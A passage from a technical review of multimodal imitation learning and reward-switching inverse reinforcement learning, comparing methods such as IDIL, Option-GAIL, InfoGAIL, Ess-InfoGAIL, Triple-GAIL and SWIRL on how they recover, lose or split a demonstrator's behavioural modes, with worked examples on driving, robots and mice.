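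Accuracy per time step can also be high even when a model misses a mode. In the motorway recording, labelling all hundred steps as "follow" is 90% accurate but misses the overtake. Zhu and colleagues instead check the boundaries between skills, which a model that never switched would fail to predict. They count a predicted boundary as correct if it falls within four time steps of the true one.

### High returns without intents, and the reverse

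The returns rank the methods differently. The hierarchical methods below had the same 20% of labels, while plain IQ-Learn had none:

| Task | Demonstrator | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | −4.9 | −3.3 | 22.3 |
| Five landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | −12.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| Boxes, program | −46.8 | −45.7 | −200.0 | −70.6 | −46.0 |
| Boxes, human with robot | −67.6 | −65.6 | −200.0 | −155.2 | −68.2 |

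IQ-Learn matched the human demonstrators' return although it doesn't model intents. The boxes can go to the truck in any order, so a policy needs only one good order to score well, and its return doesn't show whether it always used the same one. But IQ-Learn did badly with the landmarks, where demonstrators move in opposite directions from the same position.

IDIL's return on the human task was almost the same without labels, at −68.3. Labels can therefore change what the intents stand for without visibly affecting the return. On the program's box task, Option-GAIL and IDIL-J had similar intent accuracy (0.38 and 0.32) but very different returns.

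A method can identify intents accurately and still fail at the task. The clearest example comes from tests of DTIL, a team version of IDIL that Seo and Unhelkar published in 2025. DTIL learns two policies for each team member, again with IQ-Learn, and each member sees only part of the environment. In a box-moving task with simulated teams, BTIL identified the two members' subtasks correctly on 90% and 91% of steps, compared with 78% for both under DTIL. But BTIL never completed the task, while DTIL matched the demonstrators' return of −99. BTIL learns only from recordings, so its training didn't include recovering from its own errors.

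DTIL was more accurate than Option-GAIL for all eight simulated team members in these tests. Its accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and Option-GAIL's from 0.25 to 0.68.

### What held Option-GAIL back?

IDIL's developers ran the comparison themselves. They chose IDIL's settings by a systematic search but used Option-GAIL's published settings, which came from simulated robots. They ran only three trials, and Option-GAIL's accuracy on the human recordings had a standard deviation of 0.3. Two runs at chance and one at 0.72 would produce about the same mean and spread, so one Option-GAIL run may have beaten IDIL's average.

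The box tasks put Option-GAIL at a further disadvantage. Its original code did not accept discrete states, so Seo and Unhelkar converted each state into a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the state. Under this encoding, neighbouring positions look no more alike than distant ones. The human task has about 39,000 states, but the 44 training recordings contain only about 3,000 steps. A discriminator can therefore reject almost anything the policy does because the exact state is missing from the recordings. Seo and Unhelkar suggest that Option-GAIL failed on these tasks because of the large input. IQ-Learn, which has no discriminator, coped with the same encoding.

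This explanation doesn't apply to the landmarks, where the state is just two numbers and Option-GAIL still scored at or near chance. Adversarial training might be responsible. IDIL-J helps test this because it has Option-GAIL's objective without the discriminator. With three landmarks, accuracy was 0.44 for Option-GAIL, 0.64 for IDIL-J and 0.93 for IDIL. On the program's box task, IDIL-J was slightly less accurate than Option-GAIL. Removing the discriminator therefore accounts for at most part of IDIL's advantage.

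Seo and Unhelkar attribute the rest to splitting the problem, but IDIL-J differs from IDIL in other ways too. IDIL trains a separate network for each intent, while IDIL-J uses a shared network that takes the intent as input. IDIL-J also needs an extra training step to extract its two policies from Q, which for discrete choices relies on the Gumbel-softmax approximation. IDIL-J came close to the demonstrator's return on six simulated robot tasks, so it isn't broken in general. A cleaner test of splitting would keep adversarial training but give Option-GAIL two discriminators, one for each of IDIL's occupancy measures.

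### GO-DICE: several correct segmentations of one task

*GO-DICE* (Jain and Unhelkar, 2023) learns without a simulator, which raises the question of which intents count as the true ones. It was used to train a simulated arm to pick up and place one, two or three objects from a fixed set of expert and imperfect recordings. GO-DICE infers options in the same way as Option-GAIL. The discriminator in GO-DICE compares the expert recordings with the whole set, and the method uses the result to weight each recorded step in cloning. The discriminator never evaluates the learner's own behaviour, so the two are not trained against each other.

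Adding options without labels did not reliably help. Six options performed poorly with two objects, and nine options brought no improvement with three objects. Returns rose when Jain and Unhelkar supplied labels for the expert recordings. They tried labelling each step by the movement (reach, grasp or place), by the object, and by both. Labelling by both gave the highest return.

All three sets of labels describe the same demonstrations correctly, so an intent-accuracy score depends partly on which set the researchers chose. A method that divided the task by object would score poorly against labels for movements, even though its division was real. *GO-DICE* evaluates its policies mainly by return, so its results don't show whether the unlabelled options matched any of the three sets.

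### Giving the model an intent to carry out

Intent accuracy measures whether a model can recognise an intent, but a model can also be tested on whether it carries one out. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, recorded 40 people working with a simulated robot on two tasks and trained BTIL with 30% of the intent labels. They then fixed the model's intent and ran it 1,000 times for each one, allowing 20 steps to finish the subtask:

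| Task | Intended subtask | A different subtask | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Flood rescue | 58% | 4% | 39% |

The model rarely completed the wrong subtask, so its intents mostly had the right meaning. It more often failed to complete any subtask, especially in the flood task, where success ranged from 38% for reaching a campsite to 88% for reaching the city hall. Directed-Info GAIL similarly segmented a grasp correctly but couldn't perform one.

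Seo and colleagues also used the model to coach new participants. When the inferred intents suggested that the person and the robot were pursuing conflicting goals, the coach paused the task and recommended a plan. In the box task, the 30 people with a coach scored 90.8 on average, compared with 78.6 for the 30 without one. In the flood task, the averages were 6.1 and 5.3. The system helped, but it might have done so even if the inferred intents were wrong, because the recommended plan was the best one available. Giving a third group the same kind of advice at random moments would show how much the inference contributed.

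## Imbalanced demonstrations: rare modes lost and common modes split

A driver passes slower cars on the left in 90% of the recorded drives and on the right in the other 10%. A learner with two codes can fail on these recordings in four ways:

| Failure | What the learner does | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered mode | It never passes on the right. | Coverage: the share of demonstrated modes that appear in its drives |
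| Averaged modes | It steers between the two sides and hits the slower car. | Entropy over modes: how unsure a mode classifier is about each drive |
| Split mode | Both codes mostly pass on the left, and differ only in lane position. | Agreement between the codes and mode labels |
| Ignored codes | It drives the same way under both codes. | Change of behaviour when only the code changes |

Coverage needs a limit on how far a drive can be from the nearest demonstration and still count as a match. ASE's clip matching had no such limit. The entropy has a similar weakness, because a classifier can assign a label with high confidence to behaviour absent from its training data.

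Some failures show up in only one of these measurements. Suppose a learner has three codes, two for passing on the left and one for passing on the right. It covers both modes, each code produces only one mode, and changing the code changes the driving. The split shows only when the codes are compared with the mode labels. Normalised mutual information divides the information that codes and labels share by the average of their entropies. If the two left-hand codes are equally common, it is 0.51 here instead of 1. The semicircles in Circle-World were a split of this kind. ASE's diversity term penalises a policy for ignoring its codes, which can be a cause of option collapse, but a policy can satisfy that term by splitting a common mode.

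The return is not a reliable sign of any of these failures. It can stay high when the policy leaves out a mode, as in the example of carrying boxes in a single order, and also when the policy splits a mode or ignores the codes. Averaging lowers the return if it causes crashes, but clumsy steering also lowers it. Vahabpour and colleagues get more information from rewards by giving each mode its own reward function and matching codes to modes in the most favourable way. A robot that walks in only one of six directions then scores well on only one of the six reward functions. However, this method requires knowing the modes in advance.

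### How the divergences treat an uncovered mode

Training rarely reaches an exact match, so it matters how the objective weighs the errors that remain. Let E be the demonstrator's distribution over behaviours and π the learner's. The forward Kullback-Leibler divergence averages over what the demonstrator does, and the reverse divergence averages over what the learner does:

KL(E ‖ π) = Σ_x E(x) log( E(x) / π(x) )

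KL(π ‖ E) = Σ_x π(x) log( π(x) / E(x) )

GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, M = (E + π)/2:

JS(E, π) = ½ KL(E ‖ M) + ½ KL(π ‖ M)

If the side of the pass is the only thing that varies, the three divergences in nats are:

| Learner's share of right-hand passes | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (exact match) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
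| 1% | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 0.01% | 0.596 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 0% | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 |

The forward divergence grows without limit as the rare mode disappears. The other two level off, so a learner minimizing either of them gains almost nothing by keeping a mode it has nearly lost.

If the learner crashes in 10% of its drives, which the driver never does, and otherwise matches the driver, the two KL divergences swap values. The forward divergence is 0.105 and the reverse is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is again 0.036, so by GAIL's measure this learner is as close to the driver as one that never passes on the right.

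*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) tested this trade-off with an expert who picks action a or b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner chooses among three policies: always a, always b, or a mixed policy that sometimes picks c. The reverse divergence favours a single action, and the forward divergence favours the mixed policy. In the main test, the Jensen-Shannon divergence also favoured the mixed policy. It follows from the definition of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that this preference holds as long as the mixed policy picks c less than half the time. The results were similar in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre cell, where only the reverse divergence led the learner to commit to one way around that cell.

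Ke and colleagues conclude that imitators should minimise the reverse divergence, because one mode is enough in many tasks. This makes sense for a robot that can pass a tree on either side. But minimising the reverse divergence avoids averaging modes at the risk of missing some, so it doesn't help someone who wants to recover all of the demonstrator's modes.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe GAIL as more mode-seeking than behaviour cloning, whereas Ke and colleagues mostly group the two together as mode-covering. These descriptions seem to conflict, but they use different comparisons. Cloning minimises a forward divergence over actions, AIRL minimises the reverse divergence between occupancy measures, and GAIL lies between them.

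The direction of the divergence matters only if the learner cannot match the demonstrator exactly, since all three divergences are zero at an exact match. Conditioning a Gaussian policy on a latent code, as InfoGAIL does, removes one reason for averaging across modes, but limited data and unfinished training still leave errors, and the divergence determines how heavily each is penalized.

Neither paper tested its claims about modes on a complex robot. Ke and colleagues trained simulated robots on demonstrations with a single mode, and training was reliable only after they mixed in some of the true reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced FAIRL, a version of AIRL that uses the forward divergence, and compared both methods with cloning on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations of a running ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. Both directions of the divergence therefore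 worked far better than cloning, which supports their view that the main benefit comes from matching the states the demonstrator visits. They say testing whether mode-seeking helps would require demonstrators with several modes.

### The reward for a rare mode

A policy never sees the divergence itself. It receives a reward for each state-action pair it produces, and this reward depends on the ratio of the demonstrator's occupancy to its own. If ℓ is the logarithm of that ratio, AIRL's reward is ℓ, GAIL's is log(1 + exp ℓ), and FAIRL's is −ℓ exp ℓ. For a learner that passes on the right in 1% of its drives, compared with the driver's 10%, an ideal discriminator gives these rewards:

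| Method | Right-hand pass | Left-hand pass |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL (reverse KL) | 2.30 | −0.10 |
| GAIL (Jensen-Shannon) | 2.40 | 0.65 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | −23.0 | 0.09 |

AIRL and GAIL both encourage more right-hand passes. FAIRL strongly discourages them, even though only its divergence grows without limit when a mode is missing. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that FAIRL severely penalizes the policy in regions where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy does. They suggest that the policy first spreads over low-probability regions and then moves inwards. A forward divergence therefore doesn't ensure that a nearly lost mode recovers during training.

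Under any of these methods, a learner that never passes on the right receives no reward for doing so, even if the discriminator would rate such a pass highly. Random exploration could easily produce a slightly different steering angle, but is much less likely to produce a complete manoeuvre.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for better reward formulas by having a language model combine and modify existing ones, including the three above. They kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the demonstrations in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. The resulting method, DAIL, outperformed GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL on simulated robots and small video games. In principle, the Wasserstein distance can detect a missing mode, because part of the learner's distribution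 would have to move to it. But the demonstrations for each task all came from a single trained policy, so the results don't show whether DAIL preserves rare modes.

### Why equally likely codes split the common mode

InfoGAIL adds a problem of its own, because it draws its codes from a fixed distribution. With two equally likely codes and a 90/10 driver, no policy can match the driver and also give each side its own code. The best it can do is to pass on the left under the first code and on the right in 20% of drives under the second. Half of 20% is the required 10%. If the side is the only difference between the codes, the information that the behaviour carries about the code is:

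H(0.1) − ½ H(0) − ½ H(0.2) = 0.325 − 0 − 0.250 ≈ 0.07 nats

Here H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. Other uses of the codes give far more information:

| What the codes do | Right-hand passes | Information (nats) | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First always left, second right in 20% of drives | 10% | 0.07 | 0 |
| One code for each side | 50% | 0.69 | 0.10 |
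| Codes differ in lane position, each passes right in 10% of drives | 10% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Codes differ in lane position, neither passes right | 0% | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The third solution scores best on InfoGAIL's objective for any positive weight on the information term, since it matches the driver perfectly and makes the code fully recognisable. It needs an incidental feature that already divides the recordings in half, which here is the lane position. The codes are then independent of the side of the pass, so their normalised mutual information with the labels is zero. The first solution scores far lower on the objective, but its normalised mutual information is 0.15.

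The table also shows how a rare mode can disappear. Giving the rare mode its own code makes it five times as common as in the recordings, which leaves the policy further from them than dropping the mode would. A policy that can't match the driver exactly may therefore score better on this objective by dropping the right-hand passes and using both codes for variations of the left-hand pass.

Learning the codes' probabilities solves part of the problem. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one code for each side matches the driver exactly and gives 0.33 nats of information. But splitting the common mode with equally likely codes still gives 0.69 nats. If the objective leaves out the codes' entropy, the two solutions tie. The information term doesn't favour the driver's own modes in either case.

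### Ess-InfoGAIL: learned code frequencies and a few labels

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) combines learned probabilities with a few labels. It gives the policy a discrete code for the mode and a continuous code for style within the mode, such as the size of a circle. The method makes three changes to InfoGAIL.

1. The code posterior also trains on labelled demonstrations, so that the first code means the first labelled mode. Labels cover between 0.5% and 2% of the data.
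2. The probabilities of the discrete codes change during training. The Gumbel-softmax trick lets the adversarial objective adjust them along with the policy.
3. On unlabelled demonstrations, the posterior learns to classify confidently while keeping its average predictions close to the learned code probabilities.

The third change uses the unlabelled data to sharpen the boundaries between modes. Assigning every demonstration to the same code would give high confidence, but the comparison with the learned probabilities prevents this.

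Fu, Tang and colleagues tested the method on a point tracing four kinds of circle, two robot arms with six possible targets each, and a walker and a humanoid that ran forwards, ran backwards or balanced. The arms could not observe which target was the right one. The most common mode had up to 100 times as much data as the rarest. A separately trained classifier identified the mode of the learner's behaviour, and the normalised mutual information between modes and codes was:

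| Method | Labels | Circles | Reaching arm | Pushing arm | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | none | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | none | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| ACGAIL | all | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, fixed code probabilities | 0.5–2% | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

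Elastic-InfoGAIL learns the code probabilities without labels, and its average over the five tasks is 0.57, the same as InfoGAIL's. Fixing the probabilities in Ess-InfoGAIL lowers its average by only 0.04. Most of Ess-InfoGAIL's improvement therefore comes from the labels and how the method uses them, which is consistent with the calculation for the 90/10 driver. The comparison is imperfect because Elastic-InfoGAIL also contains a loss designed for images, which Fu, Tang and colleagues had to adapt.

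Surprisingly, ACGAIL did worse than Ess-InfoGAIL even though it had labels for all the data. Fu, Tang and colleagues suggest that the imbalance misled its classifier. They gave Ess-InfoGAIL the same amount of labelled data for each mode. But to collect a balanced set, someone has to know that the rare modes exist and find examples of them. On the motorway, this means searching thousands of drives for the few that pass on the right. The user also has to set the number of modes in advance.

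The tests of imbalance don't show how much of InfoGAIL's poor performance is due to imbalance and how much to the task, because the paper reports no test with equal amounts of data for each mode. On the reaching arm, raising the ratio between the most common and the rarest mode from 20 to 200 lowered Ess-InfoGAIL's score from 0.70 to 0.63 and InfoGAIL's from 0.33 to 0.29, so InfoGAIL was already doing badly at the mildest imbalance. Plain GAIL scored between 0.15 and 0.44 although it has no latent code, so small differences at the lower end of this scale probably mean little.

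Ess-InfoGAIL coped reasonably well with more modes. Going from two targets to twelve lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.61.

### Separating the modes by cloning

The self-organising method of Vahabpour and colleagues, the cloning method that did well on the circles, ties codes to the recordings without labels. It alternates between picking the best-fitting code for each demonstration and improving the predictions, which is a hard form of expectation-maximisation, similar to k-means clustering. An adversarial version starts from the cloned policy and adds GAIL's reward while continuing to minimise the cloning loss. That loss keeps the codes' meanings stable, so the method needs no mutual-information term.

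Both versions separated the modes much better than InfoGAIL. The returns below use the most favourable match between codes and modes:

| Task | Cloning only | Cloning with GAIL | InfoGAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, forwards or backwards | 222 | 1,533 | 484 | 1,686 |
| Ant, six directions | 1,073 | 1,023 | −15 | 1,032 |
| Humanoid, six directions | 5,996 | 5,458 | 1,334 | 6,207 |
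| Walker, six velocities | 1,915 | 1,699 | 947 | 1,965 |
| Hopper, six velocities | 2,222 | 2,015 | 1,217 | 2,230 |

Adding GAIL lowered most scores slightly but greatly improved the cheetah's. On an arm that reached for targets throughout a cube, the reached positions had an entropy of 2.05 nats with cloning only and 1.89 with GAIL added, both close to the demonstrator's 2.18. With InfoGAIL, the entropy was only 0.27. Adversarial training therefore reduced coverage somewhat even when cloning had already found the modes, but far less than it did in InfoGAIL.

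In the velocity tasks and the arm task, the demonstrators chose among the modes uniformly, so these results don't cover imbalance. The method has no fixed code probabilities that would force a rare mode to become common, but its loss weights each mode by how much data the mode has.

Suppose, for example, that the driver steers by 0 or 2 degrees in the common mode, equally often, and by 5 degrees in the rare one, and that each of two codes predicts a single angle. If one code covers the common mode and the other covers the rare mode, the average squared error is 0.90. If one code covers 0 degrees and the other covers both 2 and 5, the error is only 0.74, so the method splits the common mode. With equal amounts of both modes, the errors would be 0.50 and 1.50, and the method would separate the modes correctly. A third code would solve the problem here, but the user would have to know that the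 driver's two modes need three codes.

### Labels for every demonstration

If every demonstration has a mode label, the discriminator can check whether the policy's behaviour belongs to the requested mode. *BAGAIL* (2024) changes the discriminator so that the policy earns a reward only for behaviour that is both realistic and in the correct mode. A driver told to pass on the right earns no reward for a perfect pass on the left. The method first clones the demonstrations separately for each mode, which gives the policy a starting point in the rare modes. In the reported experiments, it distinguished the modes accurately on imbalanced data and came close to the expert in each.

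*Triple-GAIL* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds a selector that chooses the mode from the current state and the previous action. The discriminator compares triples of state, action and mode label from three sources: the demonstrations, the policy acting under a demonstrated label, and the selector labelling the policy's behaviour. The selector also learns directly from the true labels.

Triple-GAIL learned from recordings of real cars on Interstate 80 in California, with rules that labelled each trajectory as a left lane change, a right lane change or keeping the lane. Its selector chose the right label 90.7% of the time. A selector trained in advance and then frozen was right 83.2% of the time, and removing the direct training on labels lowered Triple-GAIL's accuracy to 69.6%. The car got through the road section without a collision in 80.9% of trials, compared with 73.9% for GAIL. In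 a strategy game against two built-in opponents, Triple-GAIL won 73.9% and 68.3% of games. With the true labels in place of the selector's choices, it won 78.9% and 76.3%, so the selector's errors lowered its win rate.

The driving data contained 50 trajectories of each kind, although drivers keep their lane most of the time. This balance helps keep the lane changes from being lost in training, but it makes the selector overestimate how common they are. Suppose an observation is three times as likely before a lane change as when the driver keeps the lane. A selector trained on equal numbers of both gives the change a probability of 75%. If only 10% of real situations lead to a change, the correct probability is 25%. A selector that acts on the higher figure changes lanes too often, unless someone corrects it for the true frequencies.

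### When the code can switch

There is little evidence that these remedies work when behaviour changes within a trajectory. Each demonstrator in Ess-InfoGAIL kept to a single mode, and none of the tests changed the code partway through. Triple-GAIL's selector can change the label at any moment while driving, but each training episode had one fixed label. The selector's accuracy therefore measures whether it recognises the manoeuvre, not whether it starts one at the right time.

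Vahabpour and colleagues did change the latent code during a run, but they did it by hand, and the ant had no rule for deciding when to turn. It had learned from demonstrations that each kept to one of six directions. The version trained only by cloning often toppled over after sharp turns, while the version with GAIL switched between all six directions. GAIL let the ant practice in states outside the demonstrations, which seems to have been enough for it to recover.

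A method that has to learn that rule can also miss a transition or switch too often, even if every code stands for the right mode. A learner that redraws its code at every step, like the coin-tossing policy on the motorway, spends the right share of time in each mode but starts about nine times as many overtakes as the driver. Its coverage, entropy and agreement with the labels can all be perfect. Counting the transitions and measuring how long each mode lasts reveals the error.

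Missed transitions are also a form of imbalance, since a switch takes up only one step of a long recording. Best-path labelling, which Option-GAIL uses, makes short modes especially easy to lose. If the learner keeps its option with probability 0.98 at each step, a detour into another option and back multiplies the path's probability by (0.02/0.98)², or about 1/2,400. To offset this, the second option must give each action about 2.2 times the probability that the first does over a ten-step overtake, and about 13 times over a three-step swerve. The learner may therefore assign the swerve to "follow", even if a spare option would fit the swerve better.

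A mode can also be missing because the high-level policy never selects it. If the learner never switches from "follow" to "overtake", its drives contain no overtakes, just as if it had never learned to pass a car. Setting the option to "overtake" by hand distinguishes the two cases. If the car then overtakes properly, the low-level policy has learned the mode and the problem is in the high-level policy.

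## Reward-switching inverse reinforcement learning: what it recovers in comparison

Reward-switching IRL describes each stretch of a recording by what the demonstrator wanted and derives the actions from that. An "overtake" option, by comparison, reproduces how a driver pulls out and passes but contains no goal, so it can't show whether the driver wanted something new or was still trying to arrive soon. Much of the work on reward-switching IRL comes from studies of animals and traffic, where researchers care more about explaining the behaviour than about having a robot repeat it.

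### A hidden aim that determines the actions

The model has K reward functions. At each step t, a hidden state z_t selects one of them, and the demonstrator acts near-optimally for it:

π_z(a|s) = exp Q_z(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q_z(s,b)

Q_z(s,a) = r_z(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_z(s′)

P(s′|s,a) is the environment's transition probability, and V_z(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Some versions define V_z(s′) as the maximum of Q_z over actions at s′, and others use IQ-Learn's log-sum-exp. As in IQ-Learn, "near-optimal" means that better actions are more likely. Q_z is calculated as if reward z stayed active forever, so a demonstrator who wants water does not yet plan the walk home.

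The hidden state changes with probability p(z_t|z_t−1,s_t). Leaving out the environment's own transitions, which do not depend on the rewards, the likelihood of a recording is:

L = Σ over z_1…z_T of { p(z_1) π_z_1(a_1|s_1) · Π_t≥2 p(z_t|z_t−1,s_t) π_z_t(a_t|s_t) }

This is the likelihood of the option model, with the switching rule as the high-level policy and π_z as the low-level policy. It adds only the requirement that each low-level policy be near-optimal for some reward.

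Expectation-maximisation fits the rewards and the switching rule, just as it can fit the policies of an option model. Refitting a reward means solving for its action-value function Q_z, which normally requires knowing the transition probabilities.

The extra requirement has no effect if the reward can take any value for every state-action pair, because the rewards can then encode the action probabilities, as they can in H-AIRL. An unrestricted reward-switching model therefore fits recordings exactly as well as an option model.

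### Two ways to overtake and one way down a corridor

Suppose a driver values passing on the left and passing on the right equally. Both sides then have the same probability under a single reward, so reward-switching inverse reinforcement learning needs no hidden state to account for the two modes of behaviour. InfoGAIL would ideally use two codes, one for each side.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts rewards differently. It gives each strategy its own reward even when the intention is the same, so the two sides would also count as two modes there.

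The opposite case is a mouse in a corridor that ends at a junction, with water down the left branch and home down the right. The mouse walks forward whether it wants water or home, so its behavior in the corridor doesn't show which it wants. Suppose it turns left with probability 0.9 when it wants water and 0.1 when it wants to go home, and both aims are equally likely beforehand. A left turn then raises the probability that it wants water from 0.5 to 0.9.

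The turn at the junction also affects the aim inferred for earlier steps in the corridor. If the aim persists with probability 0.98 per step, the probability of "water" ten steps before the junction is 0.77. This figure depends only on the later turn and the assumed persistence, not on the mouse's behaviour at that moment, so a confident label is weak evidence of when the mouse decided.

An option method would normally use one option for the whole corridor. It needs two only if something earlier predicts which way the mouse will turn at the junction, as when the mouse alternates between water and home. A latent code that records the last place visited then improves the prediction at the junction, even though the mouse walks down the corridor the same way under both values of the code.

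### Closing one of the paths

The difference between options and rewards matters most when the environment changes. Suppose the driver passes on the left in 47% of encounters, passes on the right in 47% and stays behind in 6%. A single reward can reproduce these figures, and so can two options. Two equally common rewards can also reproduce them if one produces 90% left, 4% right and 6% staying behind, and the other swaps the left and right figures.

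Now a closed lane rules out passing on the right, and the values of the other two actions stay the same:

| Model | Left | Right | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Two rewards | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Two options, not retrained | 47% | 47% attempted | 6% |

When the right lane is closed, the reward models rescale the probabilities of the remaining actions. The driver who prefers the right previously chose left and waiting in a ratio of 4 to 6, so the models predict that this driver will now wait 60% of the time. All three models fitted the original recordings equally well, so only a test with the lane closed could distinguish them.

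The last row assumes that the option policies do not respond to the lane closure. Further training in a simulator with the lane closed could teach them to avoid that lane, but GAIL's discriminator would still compare their driving with drives in which the lane was open.

Suppose a barrier closes the left branch of the mouse's maze, but a longer loop through the right branch still reaches the water. A planner with the water reward turns right and takes the loop, while a copied "turn left" option runs into the barrier. Both aims now begin with a right turn, so they can be distinguished only later in the path. These predictions hold only if the reward is attached to the water's location. A reward for turning left at the junction would fit the original recordings just as well but would send the planner to the barrier.

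### Nguyen, Low and Jaillet: grid worlds and taxi routes

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) asked whether different rewards can explain different parts of a demonstrator's behaviour when no single reward explains all of it, a question early work on IRL had left open. They defined each reward as a weighted sum of state features, took the transition probabilities as given, and used two rewards in every test.

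The first test was a five-by-five grid of land and water. One reward function was higher on land, the other was higher on water, and both rewarded reaching the destination. The simulated demonstrator could switch between them at only two cells. In the second grid, its goal was either to reach the destination or to return to the start, and it gave up with probability 0.27 at each barrier it met on the way to the destination.

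In the second grid, Nguyen and colleagues removed every recording that passed one of the barriers. The switching rule used a feature that marked barriers, so the method could still predict the switch there, and its estimate was very close to the true probability. This tests how well the method predicts switching in an unvisited state, but it doesn't test the rewards.

The real data were the GPS traces of 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. The taxi's speed could influence the switching rule but not the rewards. One learned reward strongly penalised distance from the destination, and the other favoured two particular roads. With three rewards, two came out similar.

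In all three tests, the model gave the recordings a higher likelihood than a version with one fixed reward per trajectory. In the grids, this likelihood was close to the likelihood under the true demonstrator. However, the likelihoods were averaged over all recordings, including those used for fitting. When all 59 taxi trips were in the training set, the average did not measure how well the model predicted unseen trips. The true reward at each step was known in the grids, but Nguyen and colleagues reported likelihoods, not the share of steps where the model identified the reward correctly.

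The researchers label one taxi reward "driving directly to the destination" and the other "detouring", but these labels are also open to another reading. In their example trip, the driver switches to the "direct" reward on turning off towards one of the detour roads and keeps it while driving along that road. A driver who always wanted to arrive soon might also change route when traffic slowed. Because the rewards could not depend on speed, the model could represent this only as a change of intention.

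### Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris: an unknown number of skills

Sharma and colleagues cited the method in *Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) as a forerunner of theirs. That earlier method describes each skill by a reward that the demonstrator is assumed to maximise, and it has to find both the rewards and the boundaries between skills in unlabelled recordings.

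The method infers the number of rewards from the data, using a nonparametric prior that allows any number but makes each additional reward less likely unless it explains the data better. Ranchod and colleagues tested the method on a driving task and a simulated quadcopter obstacle course and reported that it recovered the demonstrated skills better than earlier methods.

A nonparametric prior avoids fixing the number of states in advance but introduces another choice. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) warn that a common prior of this kind, the Dirichlet process mixture, models persistence poorly, often creating redundant states and switching rapidly between them. A "sticky" version reduces the problem by favouring the current state, but the number and length of the segments then depend on how strongly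 it does so. Directed-Info GAIL's penalty on switching raised the same difficulty in Circle-World.

The segments can also become options. In *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, Cockcroft, Mawjee and colleagues (2020) segment the recordings, infer a reward for each segment, and then learn where each resulting option can start and stop. The rewards here help produce options, so the two families of methods can be used in sequence.

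### SWIRL: rewards that depend on the previous location

Animals often act on something that happened earlier, so SWIRL, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025), accounts for history in two ways. The probability of switching rewards depends on the animal's location, and the reward can depend on its last few locations.

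Ke, Wu and colleagues first tested SWIRL on 200 simulated trajectories of 500 steps, with a "home" reward and a "water" reward. The water reward was given for arriving at a water port or leaving it, but not for staying. They fitted the model to 80% of the trajectories and tested it on the rest. Only the versions with location-dependent switching labelled the test steps accurately and reliably, and only the full version, whose reward also depended on the previous location, recovered the rewards accurately.

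The main test used ten thirsty mice that moved freely through a dark maze of 127 nodes for seven hours. The water port gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers cut the data into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. They compared models with two to five rewards and chose three rewards, which they named "water", "home" and "explore". The full version predicted held-out trajectories better than the versions without history and a single-reward model.

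In the held-out example shown, visits to the port consistently fell near the end of "water" segments, and visits to the maze entrance typically fell at the end of "home" segments. SWIRL did not receive either location in advance. This is not fully independent evidence for the labels, though, because the port visits are part of the movements that SWIRL segments. A segment with a high reward at the port will tend to end there whether or not the mouse was thirsty. Comparing mice that had just drunk with water-deprived mice would test the "water" label more directly.

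A third dataset recorded mice in an empty arena with no explicit reward. An earlier program had divided their movements into short units such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. Ke, Wu and colleagues kept the nine most frequent units and fitted five rewards to 159 sequences of 300 units each. Two of the rewards correlated with dopamine activity in the mice's brains, at 0.40 and 0.48. The fitting did not use the dopamine data, so the correlations are a kind of outside evidence that the maze test lacks. But the evidence covers only two of the five rewards, and moderate correlations do not confirm the segment boundaries.

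SWIRL also predicted held-out sequences in the arena better than a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state directly sets the probability of the next unit, with no reward. The researchers conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour. But in this dataset the "action" is the next unit, and the reward can depend on both the current and next units, so it is unrestricted in the sense described above. Both models can therefore represent the same behaviour, so SWIRL's advantage more likely comes from how its fitting procedure constrains the estimates than from the mice having goals.

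### PRISM and a held-out score that may contain the answer

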